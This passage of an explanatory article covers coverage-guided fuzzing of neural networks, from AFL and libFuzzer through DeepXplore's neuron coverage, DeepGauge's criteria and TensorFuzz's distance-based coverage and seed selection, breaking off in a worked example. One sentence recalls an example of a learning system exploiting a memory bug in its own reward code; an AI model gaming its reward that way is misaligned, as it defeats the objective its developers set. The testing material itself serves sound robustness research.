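# Coverage-guided fuzzing of deep neural networks: TensorFuzz and black-box testing

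## Background: fuzzing, coverage and neural networks

Coverage-guided fuzzing is an automatic way of testing software. A fuzzer takes sample inputs, changes them slightly at random and runs the program on the results. When a changed input makes the program do something new, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. In 2018, Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain applied the method to neural networks in a tool named TensorFuzz. They had to adapt it because code coverage, which fuzzers measure in ordinary programs, hardly varies in a network.

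Unguided fuzzing is older than coverage-guided fuzzing. Barton Miller named it in 1988, in a class project at the University of Wisconsin, and his team crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tried by feeding them random input. Random input takes almost no effort to generate, but most of it fails a program's first check and never reaches the code beyond it.

### The coverage-guided loop

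Two fuzzers set the pattern that the neural tools copied. Michał Zalewski released AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) in November 2013, and a community of developers now maintains a descendant, AFL++. The other is libFuzzer, from the LLVM compiler project; its original authors have since moved to a different engine, Centipede, and libFuzzer now gets little beyond bug fixes, according to the documentation, LLVM's *libFuzzer*. Both work from a corpus, a growing collection of inputs, and each input available for mutation is a seed. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, write the loop out in pseudocode, which in words comes to this:

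1. Pick a seed from the corpus.
2. Decide how many mutants to make from it.
3. Make a mutant by flipping bits, adding a small number to a byte, or deleting or inserting a block.
4. Run the program on the mutant and record the branches it takes.
5. If the program crashes, save the mutant for a programmer to look at.
6. If it does not crash but takes a branch that no earlier input took, add the mutant to the corpus. Otherwise throw it away.

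For step 4, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point when it compiles the program. It gives each block of straight-line code a random number. When the program enters a block, the inserted code combines that block's number with the previous block's and adds one to the corresponding counter in a 64-kilobyte table. The table therefore records transitions between blocks as well as the blocks themselves. After a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E, a run through A, B, C, A, E counts as new because it contains the transitions from C to A and from A to E. AFL also sorts the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7 and so on up to 128 or more), so a loop running twice for the first time counts as new, but an increase from 47 rounds to 48 does not. A rule for deciding what behaviour the tests have already exercised is called a coverage criterion.

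The criterion for keeping mutants makes a large difference to how much of a program a fuzzer covers. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of how AFL works, gives figures for GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files. The seed, a dummy text file, covered 163 transitions, and blind mutation for a comparable number of cycles reached 265. Keeping mutants that entered a new block brought the total to 1,130, while keeping those that made a new transition brought it to 2,070. AFL's full rule, which also uses the counts, reached 2,597.

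These figures measure reach, which is what the rules select for. A second trial on the same program started from a valid file and also counted crashes. AFL's full rule found one, and the other strategies found none. One crash is weak evidence that reach leads to bugs. AFL's record in practice is much better evidence, and Böhme and colleagues credit it with discovering hundreds of high-impact vulnerabilities.

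### Why partial progress matters

Böhme and colleagues explain the gain with a small program that crashes on a single word. Its logic fits in five lines:

```
if s[0] == 'b':
    if s[1] == 'a':
        if s[2] == 'd':
            if s[3] == '!':
                crash()
```

A fuzzer that generates four random characters has to get all four right at once. With 256 possible values for each character, this happens about once in 4.3 billion tries.

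Suppose instead that the fuzzer replaces one random character of a seed with another random character, and keeps any mutant that gets past a new `if`. To get past the first `if` from the seed "good", it must choose the first of four positions and then the letter "b" out of 256 characters, a chance of 1 in 1,024. The result, "bood", doesn't crash the program, but it takes a new branch and enters the corpus. Building on "bood", the fuzzer has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of getting each remaining character right, so all four steps take about 4,096 tries on average. A fuzzer that used the same mutation but always started from "good" would never find the crash, because "good" and "bad!" differ in every position.

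The figure of 4,096 depends on the fuzzer dividing its effort well among the seeds. If it makes 65,536 mutants from each seed before moving on, as in Böhme and colleagues' example of a constant schedule, the crash takes about 262,000 tries. Their remedy is to give a new seed few mutants at first, double the number each time the seed comes up again, and hold back seeds on paths that have already had more than their share. They were correcting a severe imbalance. In a ten-minute run of AFL on nm, a Unix tool that lists the symbols in a binary file, 30% of the paths received just one mutant each, while another 10% received between 1,000 and 100,000 each.

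*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, runs two fuzzers on the same program, each with 30,000 inputs and "good" as the only seed. The fuzzer without feedback got past only the first comparison. The one with feedback kept "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", and was one correct character short of the crash when its inputs ran out. These fuzzers also insert and delete characters and combine several changes at once, so the odds worked out above do not apply to them exactly. On a three-letter version of the puzzle, LLVM's sample log shows libFuzzer crashing the program soon after run 1,832, while blind guessing would take roughly 16.8 million runs. Coverage feedback explains only part of that difference, because libFuzzer by default also uses the values that the program compares its input with.

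### What a classifier computes

A neural network that sorts images into classes is a short program too. With a single hidden layer it looks roughly like this, where `x` is the list of pixel values and `@` stands for matrix multiplication:

```
h = relu(W1 @ x + b1)
z = W2 @ h + b2
p = softmax(z)
```

The matrices `W1` and `W2` and the lists `b1` and `b2` hold the weights, numbers that training has set. The function `relu` replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of `h` is the output of one neuron, its activation, and together the entries form the layer's activation vector. Deeper networks repeat the first line many times with different weights. The list `z` holds one raw score for each class, and these scores are the logits. Softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

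$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's label for an input is the class with the highest score.

Every image runs all three lines. The underlying software does contain branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many of them depend on matrix sizes. The architecture fixes those sizes, so the branches mostly go the same way for every image. AFL's counters don't help either, because a loop over 784 pixels runs 784 times whether the image is a handwritten 3 or an 8. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that almost any input image gives 100% code coverage.

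The five-line program makes its decisions through comparisons in the code, which a fuzzer can track. A classifier's decisions depend on its weights, and the code only does the arithmetic, so an accurate network and an untrained one of the same shape execute the same lines. If AFL were run on either network, it would probably keep the first image and discard nearly all the others because they added no new coverage. Its corpus would then stop growing, and it would continue fuzzing without useful feedback from coverage.

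### What a neural fuzzer has to supply

The loop itself survives the move to networks. Three of its parts need replacing.

The coverage criterion has to respond to what the network computes, since the path through the code is the same for every input. It must also be neither too easy nor too hard to satisfy, because it can't guide the search if a handful of images exhausts it or if every image counts as new. One proposal is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input has pushed above a threshold. Another is TensorFuzz's rule, which measures how far a new activation vector lies from those already seen.

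Mutation needs more care as well. AFL treats its input as a string of bytes, and a mangled file is a fair test of a program that reads files, which ought to reject it politely. A mangled image may have no right answer, and then nobody can call the network's answer wrong. Odena and Goodfellow keep their image mutants to the correct size and shape, with pixel values in the range that the training data used, and their text mutants to characters from the training vocabulary. For images they can also impose an L-infinity bound, a limit on the largest change to any single pixel. If $x$ is the seed and $x'$ the mutant, the bound requires

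$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, every pixel may change at once, but none by more than 0.1. This bound is simple to enforce but only roughly matches how people judge changes to an image. Turning one black pixel white violates it, even though no one would misread the digit. Shifting the whole image one pixel to the left usually violates it too.

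The third part is the test oracle, which *DeepKnowledge* (2024) describes as the mechanism for judging whether the software handled a test case correctly. Ordinary fuzzers can use crashes as an oracle with almost no extra work, because a crash is wrong on any input. Tools such as AddressSanitizer help them catch more errors by turning silent memory errors into crashes. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign does not crash, but returns a list of probabilities as it does for any other input.

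Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) count this among the field's worst difficulties in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. They cite an old remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would write such programs if they already knew the answers. Companies often pay outside firms to label data by hand, but this does not scale to the thousands of mutants that a fuzzer produces. Automating the labelling is circular, because a program that could reliably label any image correctly would itself be a better classifier than the one being tested.

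Neural fuzzers therefore use partial oracles. The safest checks for outputs that are wrong for any input, such as a NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined arithmetic like zero divided by zero). It raises few false alarms but cannot catch a wrong label. A second kind requires the mutant to keep the seed's label, on the assumption that the mutation has not changed what the picture shows. It raises a false alarm whenever a mutation does make the picture look like something else.

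Differential testing needs no labels. The tester runs the same input through two models and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If the input has a single right answer, disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one. The method misses mistakes that both models share. Its results are easiest to interpret when one model is meant to reproduce the other. Odena and Goodfellow use it this way to compare a network that calculates with 32-bit numbers and a copy reduced to 16 bits. In TensorFuzz, the user writes the desired check as an objective function, which flags a mutant when the network reaches the unwanted state.

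### How much the tester can see

Software testers classify fuzzers by how much information each uses about a program's internals. In Böhme and colleagues' terms, a black-box fuzzer only needs to run the program. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code, for instance by mapping every path through it and solving for inputs that follow a chosen path. AFL and libFuzzer are grey-box fuzzers because they add light instrumentation but do no deeper analysis.

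The same terms apply to neural networks, with somewhat different meanings. A white-box tester can see all the weights and activations, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the output. A grey-box tester sees limited information about the network's internals, such as the activations of one late layer. A black-box tester sees only the model's output, which may be a full list of probabilities or just the predicted label.

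When a model returns probabilities, grey-box and black-box testing differ less than their names suggest. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant that all classes share, so a tester who sees every class's probability can compare classes almost as well as one who reads the last layer directly. A tester who sees only the label has much less information.

Black-box testers measure effort in queries. One query is one input run through the model under test, so a batch of 100 images makes 100 queries. The count excludes the work of choosing mutants and checking coverage, so two methods with equal query counts can take very different amounts of time.

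### Fuzzing the model and fuzzing the library

A trained model runs on a software framework such as Google's TensorFlow, and errors can come from either. Zhang and colleagues distinguish bugs in the framework from bugs in the training data and in the learning program. Fuzzing a trained model means looking for inputs that produce errors with its particular weights, while fuzzing the framework means looking for ordinary programming errors, which would affect anyone who calls the faulty function, whatever model they run.

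David Andersen fuzzed TensorFlow with libFuzzer during a year at Google. In *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (2017), he traces the idea partly to an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that colleagues were writing at the time. In that example, a learning system accidentally exploits a memory error in the code that computes its reward. Isolating a program from the rest of the machine does not protect against such an error. Encouraged by Kostya Serebryany, who works on libFuzzer, Andersen wrote adapters that turn libFuzzer's random bytes into calls to TensorFlow functions.

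He began with the functions that decode image files. They take a single input, collections of sample files already existed, and complicated parsers are likely to have bugs. Parsers also branch constantly on the bytes they read, which makes them well suited to coverage-guided fuzzing. He found bugs in the PNG and JPEG decoders, then a subtle one in a function that converts text to numbers, and another in the parser for TensorFlow's own data format. In a few other places, a bad input shut down the whole program when it should have produced an error message.

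Andersen did not test the numerical operations, although they make up most of TensorFlow. He had no reference for the correct results and did not want to write a specification for every operation. The developers of XLA, a compiler for TensorFlow, had a reference for their own tests. They ran the same calculation on the existing CPU version and required the same answer, which is differential testing applied to a library.

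The following year, TensorFuzz also looked for numerical errors, but in trained models. It checked for NaNs so that it needed no reference to compare against. Odena and Goodfellow thank Serebryany for explaining libFuzzer to them, and Andersen joined as a co-author of the conference version (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019).

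## DeepXplore and neuron coverage: testing with full access

The first coverage criterion for neural networks appeared in 2017, a year before TensorFuzz, in a tool named DeepXplore. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wanted test inputs that differ visibly from their seeds. Researchers could already make adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to see that cause a classifier to give the wrong label. Those changes have to stay tiny because a larger one might alter what the picture shows, and someone would have to check it. DeepXplore uses differential testing instead, so it can darken a road scene or block part of it and still detect an error without human labels. In one case, a steering network correctly turns left at a bend but turns right into the guardrail when the same picture is slightly darker.

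### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues compare neurons with the statements of a program. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later layers, much as a line that never runs has no effect on the rest of the program. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons $N$ that at least one input in the test set $T$ has driven above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

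The paper's formula has "for all inputs" instead of "there is an input", but the text makes clear that one input is enough.

Take a layer of four neurons and three test inputs, with these outputs:

| Input | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the threshold is 0, $x_1$ covers $n_1$ and $n_3$, $x_2$ covers the same two neurons, and $x_3$ adds $n_2$. Coverage is three out of four neurons, or 75%. A fuzzer using this criterion would keep $x_1$ and $x_3$ and discard $x_2$, even though $x_2$ reverses which of the two active neurons is stronger. If the threshold is 0.75, only $n_1$ is covered and coverage drops to 25%.

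To show that neuron coverage was more informative than code coverage, Pei and colleagues ran ten random test inputs through each of fifteen networks, three per dataset, with a threshold of 0.75. The datasets included MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Code coverage | Neuron coverage of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
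| MNIST | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Driving video | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| PDF malware | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Android malware | 100% | 16.8%, 10.0%, 28.6% |

The table is only weak evidence for neuron coverage, since any measure that ten inputs can't bring to its maximum would have looked just as good.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence on whether neurons correspond to anything like program logic. In an MNIST network with 268 neurons, an average image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. Activation therefore carries information about what the network is recognising. But *NCCR* (2025) uses a similar observation to argue against maximising coverage. It recorded every neuron's output for 1,000 MNIST images and found strong similarities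 within each class. If each class has its own typical set of active neurons, different classes should have different coverage, and simply raising coverage makes little sense.

### Making the models disagree

DeepXplore takes a seed to which all the models under test give the same label, $c$. It picks one of the models at random, $F_j$, and looks for a change to the input that lowers this model's probability for $c$ while keeping the others' high. At the same time it tries to switch on a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far. The search maximises a single quantity:

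$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to label $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the inactive neuron. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each goal.

Suppose three models distinguish cars from faces, and each assigns a probability of 0.9 to "car" for a picture of a car. With $\lambda_1$ at 1, the first two terms come to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If changing the picture lowers the probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the score rises to 1.4, and the third model now classifies the picture as a face. If the change also raises the output of the inactive neuron, the score goes up further.

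Every term is a differentiable function of the pixels, so DeepXplore can compute the gradient. It adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the models disagree. It then saves the image, marks the neurons that the image activated and goes on to the next seed.

Before each step, the tool adjusts the gradient so that the result stays realistic. One rule changes all pixels by the same amount to simulate a change in lighting. Another changes only a small rectangle to simulate something blocking part of the lens. For Android apps, the tool may only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so the app keeps working.

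Besides using gradients, DeepXplore differs from AFL in using coverage to choose the direction in which to change an input, rather than to decide which mutants to keep. It also does not feed its results back in as new seeds. It needs the weights of every model, whereas a tool that only measured neuron coverage would need just the activations.

From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found anywhere from 789 differences for one of the PDF malware detectors to 2,000 for each of the three Android detectors. It has more trouble with nearly identical models. Pei and colleagues compared an MNIST network with copies trained on slightly different data. When 10,000 of the 60,000 training images differed, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When 100 images differed, it took 616, and when only one differed, it found nothing within the 1,000-step limit.

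### What the coverage term adds

Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero removes neuron coverage from the search and leaves everything else in place. Pei and colleagues tried this on MNIST in three runs, each with 2,000 seeds and a threshold of 0.25:

| Run | Neuron coverage, without → with the term | Differences found | Average distance from seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
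| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage by little more than a percentage point and cut the number of differences by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile. They argue that anyone can inflate the count by making tiny changes to one faulty image, and that the images found with the term were more diverse.

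The paper's measure of diversity, shown in the last column, adds up how much each pixel has changed from the seed. In this experiment the tool could alter only the lighting, so a larger total mostly means a brighter or darker picture. It doesn't show that the images expose different faults. Adding any second goal, even one unrelated to coverage, might also have changed the images more before the models disagreed.

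DeepXplore chooses its inactive neuron at random, whereas two later white-box tools, DLFuzz (2018) and ADAPT (2020), use explicit selection criteria. Both need only one model, treat a changed label as the error and try to raise the output of several neurons at once. DLFuzz offers four fixed rules, which select neurons that earlier tests activated often, neurons they activated rarely, neurons with large weights, or neurons whose output is close to the threshold. ADAPT is based on the premise that no fixed rule suits every network. It gives each neuron a weighted score based on features such as its layer, its weights and how often tests have activated it, then targets the neurons with the highest scores. As testing goes on, it shifts the weighting towards whatever has raised coverage on that network.

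### Why 25 images can cover more than 10,000

In Pei and colleagues' experiments, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. These small image classifiers have 52, 148 and 268 neurons respectively. Yet Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, reached almost 100% neuron coverage on each of their ten MNIST networks with 25 images per network. None of those images made a network fail, and Sun and colleagues concluded that high neuron coverage gives little reason for confidence.

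The threshold probably explains much of the gap. Sun and colleagues counted any output above zero. Pei and colleagues report their figures alongside a threshold of 0.75, and their curves show coverage falling as the threshold rises. The threshold has no standard value. DeepXplore uses 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, gives 0.5 and 0.75 as examples.

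Pei and colleagues also rescaled outputs when a network's layers had different output ranges. For each input, the smallest output in a layer became 0 and the largest became 1. In the four-neuron example, the outputs for $x_2$ become 0.71, 0, 1, 0 and those for $x_3$ become 0, 0.6, 1, 0. Coverage at a threshold of 0.75 then rises from 25% to 50%, compared with 75% at a threshold of zero without rescaling. After rescaling, even a very faint input covers the strongest neuron in each layer, and whether a neuron counts as covered depends on the other outputs in its layer as well as its own.

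Sun and colleagues also altered the images. Most of an MNIST image is black, with pixel values of zero, and they replaced every zero with a random value between 0 and 0.1 "to maximize the neuron coverage", describing the black pixels as input neurons that are not activated. If the input layer counted towards the total, this step alone covered nearly all of its 784 neurons. The hidden layers had at most 500 neurons in total. In a network with 300 hidden neurons, a tenth of them could have stayed inactive and total coverage would still have been about 97%. Odena and Goodfellow cite the result as coming from 25 randomly selected test images and don't mention the alteration.

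Finally, the networks have different architectures. Sun and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The LeNet models are convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a value at every position. LeNet-1 can total 52 neurons only if each filter counts as one, so some summary of a filter's many values must exceed the threshold for the filter to count as covered.

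Neuron coverage also depends on which layers are counted. When Pei and colleagues timed how quickly DeepXplore could reach 100% coverage, they left out the fully connected layers of the image networks because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Nine seeds were enough to fully cover the remaining layers of the MNIST networks. A neuron coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the scaling and the list of layers used.

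### DeepGauge's finer criteria

Neuron coverage records only whether each neuron is on or off. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) objects that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that a network's behaviour changes because the neurons' values change. "Almost every" is too strong for the network above, where 84 of 268 neurons were active, but the point about values holds. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) had already proposed criteria that use these values in *DeepGauge*.

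They first run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. For k-multisection neuron coverage, they divide this range into $k$ equal sections and count how many the test inputs reach. If $S_i^n$ is the $i$-th section for neuron $n$, then

$$\mathrm{KMNCov}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

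Suppose all four neurons in the earlier example ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and $k$ is 5. The outputs of $n_1$ were 0.9, 0.5 and 0, which fall in three sections. The other neurons reach two, three and one, so coverage is 9 out of 20, or 45%. This time $x_2$ counts as new, because it takes both $n_1$ and $n_3$ into sections that $x_1$ had not reached.

Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the training range. Each neuron has two corner regions, one above $\mathrm{high}_n$ and one below $\mathrm{low}_n$, and the criterion is the share of these regions that some test input has entered:

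$$\mathrm{NBCov}(T) = \frac{|\mathrm{Upper}| + |\mathrm{Lower}|}{2 \times |N|}$$

$\mathrm{Upper}$ is the set of neurons that some input has driven above their range, and $\mathrm{Lower}$ is the set that some input has driven below it. The three example inputs give zero coverage. A fourth input that drove $n_1$ to 1.2 would enter one of the eight regions and bring coverage to 12.5%. If these neurons use `relu`, which never outputs a negative number, no input can enter the four lower regions and coverage can't exceed 50%.

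Ma and colleagues measured both criteria on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 with the full MNIST test set. With 1,000 sections per neuron, k-multisection coverage was 64.5%, 70.4% and 68.5%, and boundary coverage was 43.3%, 9.1% and 8.6%. They then added 10,000 adversarial images from one of four methods at a time, and coverage generally rose. One method raised the boundary coverage of LeNet-4 to 16.2%. They took this as a sign that higher coverage means a better chance of finding defects. However, each enlarged set had twice as many images as the original, and they did not compare it with a set of 20,000 ordinary images.

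### TensorFuzz's objections

Odena and Goodfellow wanted to build their fuzzer on an existing coverage criterion but found none suitable. Their first objection is that neuron coverage and boundary coverage are both too easy to satisfy. Sun and colleagues' experiment supports this for neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, with the reservations above. Stricter settings are harder to satisfy, although on LeNet-1 ten random images already cover more than half as many neurons as the full test set.

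The complaint doesn't fit the measurements of boundary coverage. Ten thousand test images covered fewer than a tenth of the corner regions in LeNet-5, and 5,000 ImageNet photographs covered 2.8% of those in VGG-19, a network with about 16,000 neurons. Ordinary images and the adversarial ones that Ma and colleagues tried don't fill the regions quickly, though a fuzzer that adds heavy noise might fill them faster.

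Their second complaint is that these criteria treat neurons independently. An example in the DeepXplore paper illustrates the problem. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron are both active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. Neuron coverage doesn't require testing that combination. A picture of an ordinary nose and a picture of a red car cover the two neurons separately, so adding the clown picture wouldn't increase their coverage.

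One DeepGauge criterion does capture combinations, by recording which $k$ neurons are most active in each layer and counting the distinct patterns across the whole network. But with $k$ set to 1, the 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 different patterns in both VGG-19 and the larger ResNet-50, so a fuzzer that kept every input with a new pattern would keep nearly all of them.

Odena and Goodfellow's last objection is that neuron coverage is specialised to networks that use `relu`. This is true only when the threshold is zero, and Pei and colleagues' definition allows any threshold. With a threshold of zero, a single input would cover every neuron that uses the sigmoid, another common activation function, because the sigmoid always outputs a positive number.

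Sun and colleagues' replacement criteria depend more on the network's structure. Under the simplest criterion, two inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons switch between active and inactive from one input to the other, while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays as it was. This shows that the first neuron can affect the second on its own. The criterion requires a network whose layers come in a fixed order, each feeding the next. Many modern networks have connections that skip layers, or use attention, in which the input determines how strongly its parts influence one another. Odena and Goodfellow saw no obvious way to extend the criteria to these designs, and looked for a measure that would take little compute and work on any network without special preparation.

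## TensorFuzz: how it works

TensorFuzz keeps the loop of AFL and libFuzzer but replaces branch coverage with a distance. It stores the activations that each seed produces, and adds a mutant to the corpus when the mutant's activations lie far from all those already stored. Instead of a compiled program, it runs a TensorFlow graph, which is the network written out as a series of operations, and it can read the result of any operation in the graph. In outline:

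```
corpus = starting seeds, each with its activation vector
failures = []

while there is time left:
    parents = choose_seeds(corpus, batch_size)
    mutants = [mutate(p) for p in parents]
    coverage, metadata = run(network, mutants)

    for x, a, m in zip(mutants, coverage, metadata):
        if objective(m):
            failures.append(x)
        if distance(a, nearest_neighbour(a, corpus)) > L:
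            corpus.append((x, a))
```

The two checks at the end are separate, so TensorFuzz can report a mutant as a failure and also keep mutating it. AFL saves a crashing input but leaves it out of the corpus.

TensorFuzz runs the mutants through the network in batches because graphics processors handle many inputs in parallel. All the mutants in a batch therefore come from seeds already in the corpus when the batch began, so a promising mutant can't become a parent until the next batch. Odena and Goodfellow expect fuzzing speed to grow in proportion to the amount of hardware, as long as the machines can work with slightly different copies of the corpus.

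TensorFuzz can start from one valid input, and every later input descends from the starting seeds. Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, ran seven testing tools more than 14,000 times in total and found that the choice of seeds greatly affects the results. Most tools take a random sample of the training or test data as seeds.

### Choosing a seed

Odena and Goodfellow found that picking seeds uniformly at random worked acceptably well, but they settled on a rule that was faster. If seed $c_k$ entered the corpus at time $t_k$, the probability of choosing it at time $t$ is

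$$p(c_k, t) = \frac{e^{t_k - t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j - t}}$$

TensorFuzz favors recently added seeds, on the assumption that mutating them is more likely to produce new coverage and that this advantage fades with time. If the corpus gains one seed per time step, the newest seed has weight 1, the one before it has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and so on. The newest seed gets 63% of the picks, and the newest five together get over 99%.

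The newest seed's advantage doesn't quite fade as intended, though. The factor $e^{-t}$ appears in every term and cancels, so only the gaps between arrival times matter. If nothing new enters the corpus, the newest seed keeps its 63% of the picks indefinitely, even when mutating it finds nothing. Its share also depends heavily on the unit of time. When ten steps pass between additions, the newest seed gets more than 99.99% of the picks.

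Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, a comparison of 84 fuzzing set-ups, attribute a different rule to TensorFuzz. In their version, the fuzzer makes a shortlist (a "reservoir") of the five newest seeds and one seed drawn at random from the whole corpus, then picks one of the six with equal probability. For a corpus of 100 seeds, the two rules compare as follows:

| Seed | Exponential rule, one addition per step | Reservoir rule |
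|---|---|---|
| Newest | 63.2% | 16.8% |
| Second newest | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Fifth newest | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| The 95 older seeds together | 0.7% | 15.8% |

Both rules strongly favour recent seeds, but the reservoir rule still picks each old seed one time in 600, while the exponential rule almost never picks the oldest of 100 seeds. The reservoir rule also doesn't depend on the unit of time. Neither rule accounts for how often the fuzzer has already mutated a seed, which is Vekariya and colleagues' main criticism.

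The reservoir rule does not appear in the 2018 paper. It may come from the prototype code that Odena and Goodfellow released. According to the software directory Ecosyste.ms, that code last changed in September 2018, less than three weeks after the project page went up. The rule may also have come through DeepHunter, another neural fuzzer. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues describe a "recency-aware" strategy that DeepHunter took from TensorFuzz, and FuzzInsight is a modified DeepHunter.

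Both of these later tools use the name TensorFuzz for the seed chooser alone, which they combine with other coverage criteria such as neuron coverage. Results under that label therefore measure how well the chooser works in a different fuzzer, not how well TensorFuzz's own coverage rule works.

### Mutating the seed

TensorFuzz mutates images by adding white noise, a separate random number for each pixel, with a variance set by the user. A second version also applies an L-infinity bound, which limits how far each pixel can move from its value in the original seed. With a limit of 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.3 stays between 0.2 and 0.4 for the whole run. If the limit applied only between parent and child, the pixel could reach 0.8 after five generations. Measuring from the seed makes the mutants more likely to still show what the seed showed, however many mutations they go through.

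After adding the noise, the mutator clips pixel values to the range of the training data, so 1.05 becomes 1 if the range is 0 to 1.

For text, the mutator deletes, inserts or replaces one character at a random position. It could turn "good" into "god", "goold" or "goad".

These mutations are easy to write and need no knowledge of the network, but most of them are undirected noise. *BET* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a rival black-box tester, says that the random noise limits how efficiently TensorFuzz finds errors.

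### Coverage arrays and metadata arrays

TensorFuzz reads two sets of arrays from the network for each mutant. The coverage arrays contain the activations that it compares with earlier ones. The metadata arrays contain whatever the objective function needs. To find disagreements between a network and its 16-bit copy, for example, the user could take the first network's logits as coverage and both networks' labels as metadata. The objective function is then a single comparison:

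```
def objective(m):
    return m.label_32bit != m.label_16bit
```

In the 2019 version, Odena et al. connect this with property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that a function should always have and a tool generates inputs that might violate it.

TensorFuzz doesn't use the objective when deciding which mutants to keep, so it also keeps mutants that lead away from an error, whereas DeepXplore's search moves directly towards a disagreement because its score includes the models' probabilities. But because TensorFuzz keeps coverage separate from the objective, it can search for errors that a gradient can't guide it towards, such as NaNs. A value either is a NaN or isn't, and Odena and Goodfellow know of no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being one.

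### The nearest-neighbour rule

Two different images almost never produce exactly the same activations, so Odena and Goodfellow require a minimum difference before they count a vector as new. If $a$ is the mutant's activation vector and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the vectors in the corpus, TensorFuzz keeps the mutant when

$$\min_i \lVert a - a_i \rVert > L$$

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

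Unlike neuron coverage, this rule takes combinations of neurons into account. In the clown example, suppose an ordinary nose gives the "nose" and "red" neurons the outputs (1, 0), a red car gives (0, 1) and the clown gives (1, 1). The clown's activation vector is a distance of 1 from each of the others, so TensorFuzz would keep the clown input if $L$ were 0.5.

The user decides which activations to compare. Odena and Goodfellow say this choice is a matter of empirical tuning, and they often got good results using only the logits or the layer before them. They give no reason, but one possible reason is that many small changes in a long vector can hide a large change in one important neuron. If noise changes every activation by 0.1, the distance is $0.1\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ activations, which is 0.32 for ten logits and 10 for ten thousand activations. If one neuron changes by 3 instead, the distance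 rises to about 3 for the logits but only to 10.4 for the longer vector.

Late layers also affect the answer most directly, and short vectors take less memory and less time to compare. But two images can reach the same logits through different activations in earlier layers, and TensorFuzz then treats them as the same. Tracking the layer before the logits preserves more of these differences.

### An example with three classes

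Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C. TensorFuzz tracks the logits, $L$ is 1, and the corpus starts with one seed. The fuzzer makes the first two mutants from the seed and the third from the second mutant.

| Input | Logits | Distance to nearest vector in corpus | Decision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (4, 1, 0) | – | – | A |
| Mutant 1 | (3.8, 1.1, 0.1) | 0.24 | drop | A |
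| Mutant 2 | (2.9, 1.9, 0.2) | 1.44 | keep | A |
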